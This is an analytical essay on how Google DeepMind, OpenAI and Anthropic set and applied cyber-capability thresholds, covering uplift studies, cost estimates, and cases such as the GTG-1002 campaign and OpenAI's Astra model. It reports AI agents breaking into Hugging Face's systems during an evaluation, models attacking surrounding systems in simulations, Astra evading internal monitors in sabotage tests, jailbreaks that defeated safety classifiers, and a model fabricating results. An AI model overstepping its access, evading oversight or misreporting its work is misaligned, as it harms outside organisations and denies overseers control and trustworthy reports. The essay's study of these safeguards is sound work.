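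Easterly's objection seriously weakens the figure of 80% to 90%. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, and a model that sends thousands of requests will account for most of any such count, even if an ordinary scanning program could have sent many of them. Anthropic corrected its announcement the next day, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. The suspicion that the announcement was advertising is less convincing, because Anthropic admitted that attackers had got round its safeguards and that its model had invented results. The more important claim, that a capable group used a model at most stages of several successful intrusions, doesn't depend on the percentage, but the evidence for it is almost entirely Anthropic's own account.

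### What counts as human intervention

Anthropic had no cyber threshold for judging GTG-1002, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds did not apply to Anthropic's model. Those two companies' thresholds can still be used for comparison, but the result depends largely on whether a person's approval of a step counts as intervention.

| Threshold | If approving a step counts as intervention | If only hands-on work counts |
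|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber autonomy level 1 (2024) | Not met | Doubtful, because the group picked its targets |
| OpenAI, High, by carrying out an operation (2023) | Not met | Arguably met |
| OpenAI, High (December 2025) | Arguably met | Arguably met |

The last row doesn't change because, by December 2025, OpenAI described High as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, and a model can assist someone who approves every step. The main doubt is whether the operation was stealthy, since Anthropic detected it by monitoring its own service and did not report how many victims had noticed anything.

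The attackers' reason for approving steps matters under the 2023 wording. They may only have wanted control over a sensitive operation, in which case the model could have continued without them. But if they had to stop it from acting on passwords that did not work, the attack might have failed without them. Anthropic's description of the errors suggests that the reviews were at least partly necessary. Because nobody tried removing the people, the campaign did not show whether the model could run a complete operation alone.

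GTG-1002 fits Google's level poorly for a different reason. Google was concerned with opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security, but this group deliberately chose its targets, including major technology companies and government agencies. The attack was less automated than Google's level requires, though its targets were probably harder.

Opportunistic attackers also need much less reliability than spies do. If a gang uses a model to attack 10,000 small businesses and succeeds against 1% of them, it has 100 victims. If each attempt costs $15, the most that Singer and colleagues spent on a successful one, the gang pays $150,000, or $1,500 per victim. A spy who wants the files of one particular ministry can't make up for failures by attacking other targets.

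The controlled tests are therefore better evidence about Google's level than GTG-1002 is. In 2025, Incalmo automated whole attacks on weakly defended networks, from the first scan to the theft, without needing approval. Its failure on the university network leaves real doubt about whether it would have worked outside a laboratory. In 2026, Mythos Preview carried out a longer chain of steps, although AISI had given it access to the network. Together, these results make it likely that by the spring of 2026 the best models had reached the ability Google described, at least against small organisations with known security flaws and nobody monitoring their networks.

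These cases are much weaker evidence about the hardened targets in OpenAI's threshold. None of the controlled tests included defenders trying to stop the attack, and GTG-1002 combined a model with skilled people. In 2026, AI developers' own agents also entered outside organisations' systems.

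## Helping human attackers, and Google DeepMind's alert threshold

A model can help an attacker long before it can finish an intrusion by itself, because a person can do the parts it gets wrong. The members of GTG-1002 did this when they checked the model's false claims. OpenAI's Medium level and Google's enablement level both depended on this kind of help, called uplift.

### Faster experts and newly capable amateurs

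*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of uplift. Throughput uplift lets attackers work faster or hit more targets. Capability uplift improves people's skills, so that more of them can carry out sophisticated attacks. OpenAI's Medium level was about throughput, since it concerned making professionals faster, while Google's 2024 enablement level was about capability, since it concerned helping amateurs carry out such attacks.

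Suppose five skilled intruders attack hospitals, and another 500 people would like to but don't know how. A model that makes the five twice as fast could double the number of attacks. A model that brings 1% of the 500 to the same skill level adds five attackers, which also doubles the number of attacks. Capability uplift can therefore matter a great deal even if almost no one who tries the model reaches that level.

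Some attackers fall between these two groups. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which sets its cyber threshold for a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. A model reaches the threshold if it helps that person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate exploiting them. Such a person may gain both speed and new abilities.

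### What an experiment would need

The same developer describes an uplift study as a controlled trial that compares people who have the model with people who don't. The researchers would recruit people of similar skill, assign them to the two groups at random and give everyone the same task. The people without the model still need search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools, since a real attacker would have those. Otherwise the study would partly measure the benefit of those resources.

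Researchers would measure throughput uplift by timing experts. If experts without the model take ten hours and those with it take less than five, the model meets OpenAI's example of a large gain, "2x time saved". But experts who never finish have no finishing time. If the researchers leave them out, they may compare average experts who had the model with the best of those who didn't.

To measure capability uplift, researchers would compare how many novices succeed with and without the model, which takes many participants. If 5% succeed without the model and 20% with it, a study needs about 75 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 people in each group.

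Choosing a task for the study is also difficult. A severe attack takes skilled people weeks, so novices might all fail with or without the model, and the study would not show whether the model helps. Researchers could test one stage at a time, but the results would be hard to interpret. If the model helps with four stages out of five, an amateur is still stuck at the fifth, while an expert saves time on the other four.

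There was little controlled evidence of this kind in 2025. That March, Rodriguez and colleagues listed the types of cyber evaluation in use and cited one example of an uplift study, *CyberSecEval 3* (2024). Google DeepMind had better evidence for biology. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it considered early results from a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with either language models or only the internet. The trial used an earlier Gemini model, but it measured what people could do.

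For cyber, Google mostly tested what the model could do alone. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro did some well-defined tasks faster than humans, but an uplift study would compare people who have the model with people who don't. Outside groups had also used simulated company networks to assess both forms of uplift for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), summarizes the results only by saying that the model was capable and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

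### Putting a price on an attack

In place of a trial, Google DeepMind estimated how much a model could reduce the cost of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains seven common kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They chose these partly by analysing more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

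They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that make attacks expensive. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as the one on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and the theft of data from Equifax in 2017. For each stage, they estimated how many days a Google security specialist of average skill would need without AI, and any other expenses. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

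| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponization (preparing the malware or exploit) | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivery (getting it to the target) | 8% | 4 of 13 |
| Exploitation (using it to get in) | 10% | 4 of 13 |
| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 3% | 2 of 13 |
| Command and control (directing the captured machines) | 6% | 3 of 13 |
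| Actions on objectives (stealing data or doing damage) | 18% | 5 of 13 |

The estimates are rough, since all ten experts worked for one company and only one of them priced each of six attacks, with a colleague commenting afterwards. More seriously, the survey estimated what attacks would cost an expert. A stage that takes an expert two days might stop an amateur. A model that helped with that stage would hardly reduce the expert's costs, but it could let the amateur carry out the attack. The method therefore suits throughput uplift much better than capability uplift.

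To test a model on the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues selected 50 CTF challenges from Irregular's private library. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including 1 of the 12 hardest. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of an idea that had already failed.

The model succeeded on 40% of tasks about avoiding detection but only 6% of tasks about exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that tasks about staying hidden depend less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. They warn that evaluators give exploitation a lot of attention and often overlook stealth. They conclude that this model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities and that current AI mainly increases the speed and scale of attacks.

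Rodriguez and colleagues intended the method to produce a score for how much a model reduces the resources needed for an attack, based on measurements such as time saved. But they reported Gemini 2.0 Flash's results as the percentages of challenges it solved. To estimate the reduction from those percentages, someone has to judge how much of an attacker's work each solved challenge would replace.

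### A tenfold cut in cost

Google had rewritten its threshold in terms of cost a month earlier. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published in February, replaced the enablement level with "cyber uplift level 1". A model reached this level if it could significantly assist with high-impact attacks and make them at least ten times cheaper overall. The framework no longer mentioned amateurs, and instead described "fairly well-resourced" attackers who would hit critical businesses, governments and infrastructure more often because each attack cost them less.

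The expert survey's average figures show how demanding a tenfold cut in cost is. A model that did all the weaponization for free would cut the total cost by only 36%, or by 55% if it also did all the reconnaissance for free. To cut the total tenfold, the model would have to do all the work in the five most expensive of the seven stages for free.

The costs of some attacks are concentrated in one stage. The survey's figures imply that the final stage made up about 97% of the cost of the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, or roughly $2.6 million. Automating that stage alone would be enough to cut the campaign's cost tenfold. But for a typical attack in the survey, the threshold was high. A model that made a gang's attacks three times cheaper would let it carry out three times as many on the same budget, yet would remain well below Google's threshold.

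Google DeepMind described its CCLs as conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. For this level, at least, "conservative" is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. OpenAI classed halving the time for key tasks as only Medium, but it had at least given that gain its own level.

The 2025 version also changed the cyber autonomy level so that a model could reach it without fully automating attacks, if it drastically reduced the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations. This made the level somewhat easier to reach, though Google did not say how large a reduction counted as drastic.

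### Four models over the alert threshold

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for cyber uplift. Google ran additional tests and concluded that the model had not reached the CCL.

In August 2025, Google assessed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports separate tests for the two cyber CCLs, autonomy and uplift. In the autonomy tests, the model solved 73 of 76 easy challenges, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones. For uplift, Google used its key skills benchmark, a set of 48 challenges based on the work of Rodriguez and colleagues. The model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google judged that the model was still over the alert threshold for uplift but had not reached either CCL.

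In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. It solved two of them by shortcuts that the designers had not intended, but Google DeepMind counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google DeepMind gives the 2.5 models a score of 6, rather than the 4 it had published for Deep Think, perhaps because it combined several models' results or allowed more attempts.

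Because 11 of the 12 old challenges had been solved, they could hardly measure further progress. Google had expected this and prepared 13 harder ones with the same outside company. Each simulated a complete attack in several stages, and together they covered all seven kinds in the basket. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. Google therefore concluded that the model was over the alert threshold but still below the CCL.

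Google allowed 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the 11 out of 12 may include challenges that the model solves only occasionally. Its failure on all 13 new challenges is more convincing, because even a modest ability should have produced a success over repeated attempts.

But a model that fails to complete an attack alone may still be useful to an attacker. A model that got through four of five stages in every challenge would also score 0 out of 13, yet it could save a skilled intruder most of the work. Google DeepMind had recognised a similar problem in August, when it noted that its autonomy tests could not rule out the uplift level. The new challenges covered more kinds of attack, but Google still published only whether the model completed the whole attack.

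Google's inference would be sound if the model had failed at an expensive stage. If one stage makes up 10% of an attack's cost and a person still has to do all of it, the total cost cannot fall more than tenfold, however cheap the other stages become. Rodriguez and colleagues set the cutoff for a bottleneck at exactly that share. So if Gemini 3 Pro had no ability in even one bottleneck, it could not have met the 2.5 models' threshold for that attack. If it failed only at installation, which makes up 3% of the cost on average, a person could easily have done that stage instead. The score of 0 out of 13 doesn't distinguish between these cases, so Google had to rely on its experts' review to tell them apart.

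The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had greater cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro and was also over the alert threshold but below the CCL, according to Google's model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks AI companies' documents.

### What the alert obliged Google to do

After an alert, Google must assess the risk and write a response plan, but the plan does not have to include any particular safeguard. If the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may consist only of more testing. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that a plan might pause a release or further development if suitable safeguards weren't available. The passages on response plans in the next two versions don't include this possibility.

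Reaching the CCL has stricter consequences than crossing the alert threshold. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (September 2025), Google can publicly release a model that has reached the CCL only after an internal body approves a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google also recommends how strongly to protect the model against theft. It treats the severe risk from a model below every CCL as acceptable without a safety case. The judgement that these models had crossed only the alert threshold was therefore important.

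Google acted on the alert. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it planned more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards, and by August it had put safeguards in place. In November, it said it would continue to deploy them for Gemini 3 Pro and that it believed they substantially reduced the risk. This is a clear advantage of an alert threshold, since Google started work on safeguards without having to decide that a model was already dangerous.

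The alert became less informative over several assessments, because each new model was still below the CCL. Google might have set the alert threshold too low, or the CCL might have been further away than the company expected. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, allows a response plan to include moving the alert threshold if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL.

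Moving the alert threshold could be sensible, because staff will eventually ignore an alert that is always on. It could also let the company avoid an inconvenient warning, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which was the reason. A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) points out in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google doesn't say who can block a release, when it will involve outside experts or what happens when its own teams disagree.

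### From ability to expected harm

The CCL itself changed in September 2025, between the assessments of Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Version | Attacks by the model | Help for human attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Drastically reduces the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations | Makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper |
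| 3.0 (September 2025) | No separate level | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | No separate level | The same as 3.0 |

Google DeepMind said the new approach more directly assessed the real-world harm a model might add, whereas the old one had focused mainly on ability in isolation. This answers part of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection to benchmarks. Google DeepMind now has to consider who would use a model and how much damage they would do, as well as what the model can do. A threefold fall in cost could also count if it led to enough harm.

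But nobody can test directly for expected harm. Anthropic's 2023 definition of ASL-3 had the same weakness. Google also removed the only number in its cyber thresholds and did not define "severe". Outsiders will find it much harder to argue about whether the harm is severe enough than about whether a model makes attacks ten times cheaper.

Rewording a threshold can change a result even if the models stay the same. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for biological and other weapons in August. In November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, had not reached it under the revised framework, which the company considered better calibrated to real harm. The cyber alert remained in place under both versions, so there is no sign that the new wording made Google less cautious about cyber. But "CCL not reached" meant something different for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini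 2.5 Pro.

The loss of the autonomy level matters more for calibration, because it was the one Google threshold that clearly covered cheap, automated attacks on small organisations. By the spring of 2026, the best models could probably carry out such attacks on unmonitored networks, and Google had no level for that ability. Such a model might still reach the uplift level, but only if Google judges the attacks to be high-impact and the expected harm severe.

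In April 2026, Google raised the protection it recommends for models at the cyber CCL, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It created one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might undermine human control, but none for cyber.

### Criminals with little skill

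Records of actual misuse could be used instead of uplift trials, but they have no comparison group. The misuse attempts that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed included researching known vulnerabilities, writing scripts, making fraudulent emails more persuasive and finding sensitive documents in large collections. Most of this looks like throughput uplift. But one of their main sources was the activity of known hacking groups, many of them backed by governments, so the records provide little evidence about amateurs.

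A case of an amateur who used a model to commit a serious crime would be more relevant. An example would be someone with no security training who gets a model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and uses it to extort $500,000 from a clinic. To attribute the crime to the model, an investigator would have to show that the person could not have committed it another way, such as by buying ready-made ransomware from another criminal. The investigator would also have to establish how little the person knew, which is hard to judge from conversations with a chatbot.

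Even with good evidence on both points, the case would not meet Google's 2024 wording, which gave the disruption of critical national infrastructure as its example. A ransomware attack on one clinic is far less severe than that. The 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's national health service, one of the 13 attacks in the expert survey, comes much closer, so ransomware can be severe enough if it hits a large enough target.

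Google's current wording leaves it unclear whether the harm from small crimes should be added together. If a model enabled 1,000 such amateurs to extort $500,000 each, the total would be $500 million. "Expected harm" suggests that the total matters, while "high impact cyber attacks" suggests that each attack must be serious by itself. On the second reading, the model could enable all 1,000 amateurs without reaching any of Google's cyber thresholds.

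## How OpenAI came to treat its models as High

Gemini 3 Pro passed nearly all of Google's older tests for cyber uplift and none of the harder new ones, and Google concluded that the model was below the threshold. In February 2026 OpenAI had similarly mixed evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI applied its safeguards for High without claiming that the model had reached that level.

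### Acting without a finding

Precautionary treatment means acting as though a model has reached a threshold because the developer can't rule it out, without finding that it has.

Suppose a committee thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has reached High. It can neither conclude that the model has reached High nor rule it out, so whether to apply the safeguards depends on the cost of each mistake. If the safeguards cost $10 million in lost business and would prevent $100 million of damage by a model that is at High, they are worth applying whenever the chance is above 10%.

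OpenAI had already done something similar for biology. It warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching High in that field, and about a month later, in July, it released ChatGPT agent with the matching safeguards.

Precautionary treatment makes it harder to study whether a threshold was set at the right level. The date when a company starts treating its models as High shows when it could no longer use its tests to rule out High capability. Its models may have reached that level earlier, if the tests missed it, or may not have reached it yet.

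### The rules of April 2025

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its decisions. Medium had covered models that make professional attackers much faster, so the framework no longer had a separate level for that capability.

OpenAI also defined the two remaining levels in general terms. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at Critical creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. This version also introduced the cyber definition of High that OpenAI was still using in November 2025. Under that definition, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities.

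OpenAI worried that the extra attacks would upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It also said that a model that could work alone for long periods might break out of the restrictions and monitoring around it, and that OpenAI would then lose the ability to track all the other risks.

A model at High for cyber therefore needed three kinds of safeguard, including security against theft of the model, such as strict limits on which employees could reach it, and protection against misuse, which had to be ready before outside release. To show that the protection against misuse was sufficient, OpenAI could argue that users couldn't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people had access. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the forum post that called High vague, approved of these approaches but said it was very unclear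 how much assurance would be enough.

The third kind was protection against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI required this before large-scale use inside the company, and listed it for cyber but not for biology. The protection might include a second AI system that checks the model's actions, human approval of risky steps, or limits on what the model can access.

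OpenAI also stopped basing release decisions on scoring each model again with its safeguards on, a 2023 method it now called flawed. Under the new rules, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so OpenAI could in principle release a model at any level, including Critical.

OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified them. It said that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. It also promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination.

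### What the models of 2025 lacked

OpenAI judged both GPT-5, in August 2025, and GPT-5-Codex, in September, to be below High. In November, it compared both with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its cyber range, counting a scenario as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. GPT-5 failed all four scenarios for which OpenAI gave a result, GPT-5-Codex passed two of them, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also passed two of four new scenarios, partly solved a third by using a mistake in the set-up, and failed the fourth, which was the most sophisticated.

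Three tests counted towards the November decision: the CTF challenges, the cyber range and 34 of the 40 web applications in CVE-Bench. On CVE-Bench, the model had neither the source code nor a description of the flaw, but OpenAI's experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward and wanted to know whether the model would find them consistently.

OpenAI said the model lacked consistency. It argued that even occasional mistakes, if they formed a pattern, would rule out attacks on the scale that High describes. That standard is reasonable for an intruder who must avoid detection in a monitored network, but too strict for opportunistic gangs, which can profit even if most of their attacks fail. A model too inconsistent to count as High could still have been dangerous if such gangs used it.

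Irregular, the outside tester, thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. The Safety Advisory Group advised against classifying the model as High and asked OpenAI to explore whether to evaluate routes to cyber harm beyond the two in the framework. OpenAI said publicly that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

### The December warning

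On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. It described High models as those that can either build zero-day exploits for well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The second condition is easier to meet than the April wording, which required automation.

Some of the announced measures were already in place. OpenAI was training its models to refuse clearly abusive requests, and its monitoring could block an answer, pass the request to a weaker model or lead to action against the account. It was also working with outside experts who tried to defeat all these defences together, as a determined attacker would.

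OpenAI was still planning other measures. It said it would soon start a programme to give vetted defenders greater access, but had not decided which abilities to restrict. It also planned to offer free scans by its Aardvark agent to some open-source projects and to set up a council of experienced defenders to advise on the line between useful and dangerous abilities. Axios noted that OpenAI did not say when it expected the first model to reach High.

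After OpenAI announced that it was planning for High, it still did not treat every new model as High. It released GPT-5.2-Codex and judged that the model was very capable but below the threshold, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyber. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But the model had met all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", the test scores it used as warning signs, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was High.

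GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on CTF challenges, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87%. OpenAI ran three attempts at each of the 34 CVE-Bench challenges, or 102 in total, so the difference amounts to about three attempts and could easily be luck. Yet OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency. If OpenAI based its decision on CVE-Bench, the unpublished passing mark lay somewhere between 87% and 90%, and a model could have passed because of a few lucky attempts.

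The cyber range provided better evidence of progress. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It passed one scenario without the key technical details that earlier models had needed from OpenAI. These results show that the model could carry out many kinds of attack, but they show little about its reliability, because one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass.

Evidence from outside OpenAI gave weaker support for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. In tests by Irregular, the model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and 53% at avoiding detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%. Irregular used different software to run the two models, which may have affected the results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved no scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder benchmark that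 requires planning and adapting over many stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as "a conservative deployment posture" that warning scores can trigger.

Google had treated similar failures as enough to place Gemini 3 Pro below its threshold, while OpenAI treated successes on easier tests as enough to apply safeguards. This shows that the rule for handling doubt can matter as much as the wording of a threshold. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was the more cautious company, because the two thresholds describe different abilities.

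### How good the February safeguards were

OpenAI designed its misuse safeguards mainly for long campaigns of espionage, disruption or large-scale theft. It distinguished these campaigns from what it called conventional abuse, such as phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful actions against other people's systems. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model checked them for dangerous content. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company passed high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber tasks. OpenAI also kept a record of each account's behaviour. Anyone who logged in could use the model's cyber abilities by default, but people who often used the riskier ones had to prove their identity through a new programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

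On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 78% of dangerous requests and 89% of dangerous answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. These false alarms give some idea of the burden on honest users, though ordinary traffic would contain fewer borderline cases.

OpenAI's testers then spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past the reasoning model's checks for many different harmful requests. They found six that worked on every example and 14 that partly worked. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests.

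OpenAI released the model anyway because it thought other layers would catch people who got past this one. That is plausible, since someone who tries the same request 200 times leaves an obvious trail. But OpenAI didn't publish how often its account monitoring catches such people, so outsiders couldn't check the most important part of the argument.

Protection against the model itself was less advanced. OpenAI had monitored its employees' use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, so it couldn't stop harm as it happened. OpenAI admitted that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal case about the risks of internal use. It read its framework as requiring such a case only for models that could also act alone for long periods. It saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to sabotage or escape, and said it was speeding up work on internal safeguards.

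### From High to Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was not involved. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. It built a new test set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

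Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it used an ordinary account to gain full control.

These results are far stronger than the evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the targets were real products with serious defences. They fit the first of the two conditions for Critical, zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". But OpenAI's public evidence covers only browsers and one operating system, so outsiders have to trust its judgement that this ability extends to many systems. OpenAI gave no comparable evidence for the second condition, devising and carrying out new attack strategies from a high-level goal.

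### Whether OpenAI halted development

Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI slowed down considerably but never stopped all work on Astra.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused, for two weeks, some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models. On 7 August it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

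On 18 August, a significant number of Astra projects and the largest planned training run were still on hold, though smaller runs continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was at Critical.

OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, which requires it to specify safeguards before development continues. It had made no finding before September, and it listed stricter controls on the same day it first raised the possibility of Critical. Work that met those controls arguably satisfied the rule.

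But if precautionary treatment means acting as though the model had reached Critical, the rule applied from 7 August. At that point OpenAI was still developing some of its requirements and introducing them one project at a time. Its 2025 framework lists detailed security measures for High, but OpenAI does not appear to have published an equivalent standard for Critical. Without one, outsiders cannot tell when the company had specified enough to continue.

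OpenAI more clearly missed its earlier expectation that it would update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it said the framework still had to evolve, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later OpenAI assessed Astra under the old text. No new version seems to have appeared by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further changes in practice. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, and has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

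### How much warning the thresholds gave

OpenAI first treated a model as High 57 days after its December warning. After another 183 days, it could not rule out Critical, and 25 days after that, it found that Astra had reached Critical. Astra went on general release two days later.

| Date | OpenAI's position | Safeguards in use | What was not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Planning for High | Refusal training, monitoring, action against accounts | Special access for vetted defenders; the new two-stage monitor, still in testing |
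| 5 February 2026 | Could not rule out High | The two-stage monitor, account records, identity checks for frequent high-risk use | Monitoring that could stop harmful actions inside OpenAI as they happened |
| 7 August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical | Monitoring of all work in which Astra acted as an agent | Secure environments for all Astra work |
| 1–3 September 2026 | Astra at Critical | Stronger refusals, monitoring that can halt a task, restricted access to advanced cyber abilities | Secure conditions for some experimental training |

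For misuse by customers, the High threshold worked fairly well as a warning. OpenAI began testing its new monitor in December and had a complete set of safeguards by February, though testers could get past parts of it. Fifty-seven days would have been very little time to build the safeguards from nothing, but OpenAI had begun earlier and described the work as taking months. It first warned publicly that models would soon cross the threshold in November, 79 days before the launch. OpenAI based that warning on how quickly its models were improving, and no model had yet reached the threshold.

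The threshold did much less to prepare OpenAI for harm by its own agents. The company had described this danger in April 2025 and said in February 2026 that its internal monitoring needed work. After the July intrusion, it acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. It also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. OpenAI had therefore protected its customers' use of the models better than its own experiments. Monitoring those experiments increased the computing power they needed by roughly 20%.

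The public had almost no specific warning that Critical was near. But High was by definition the level before Critical, so OpenAI could have used the six months after February to write the missing safeguards. Anthropic's April account of Mythos Preview, which included its exploits for browsers and operating systems, was another sign that such abilities were close. Yet OpenAI did much of the work in the weeks before Astra's release, after the Hugging Face intrusion had forced it to act.

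Some of that work had clear results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI also relies on reading a model's written reasoning to spot dangerous plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reveals less in that reasoning than Sol did. Astra also sometimes managed to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when testers instructed it to.

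## Anthropic's decision to set no cyber threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named cyber as a danger in 2024 but set no cyber threshold. Anthropic therefore did not have to decide under the policy whether its models had reached one, while OpenAI spent much of 2026 deciding whether its models had reached High or Critical for cyber.

### The reasoning of 2024

Anthropic justified this choice in a few sentences, which amount to an argument with three premises:

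1. Nobody knows yet what level of cyber ability calls for stricter safeguards, or which safeguards it calls for.
2. Defenders can use the same abilities as attackers.
3. By the time models have these abilities, there may be evidence that stricter safeguards are unnecessary, for example because defenders benefit so much.

The company concluded that it should keep assessing the risk and settle on a threshold in a later version of the policy.

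The second premise explains why Anthropic treated cyber differently from biological weapons. The first can't, because it is true of both. Anthropic set its threshold for biological weapons at the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical education make and use them, and experts could argue for years about what counts as significant. But Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" for those weapons, while it thought one was possible for cyber. If a model helps software makers fix a flaw before criminals find it, the model may add little to the danger, however good it is at hacking.

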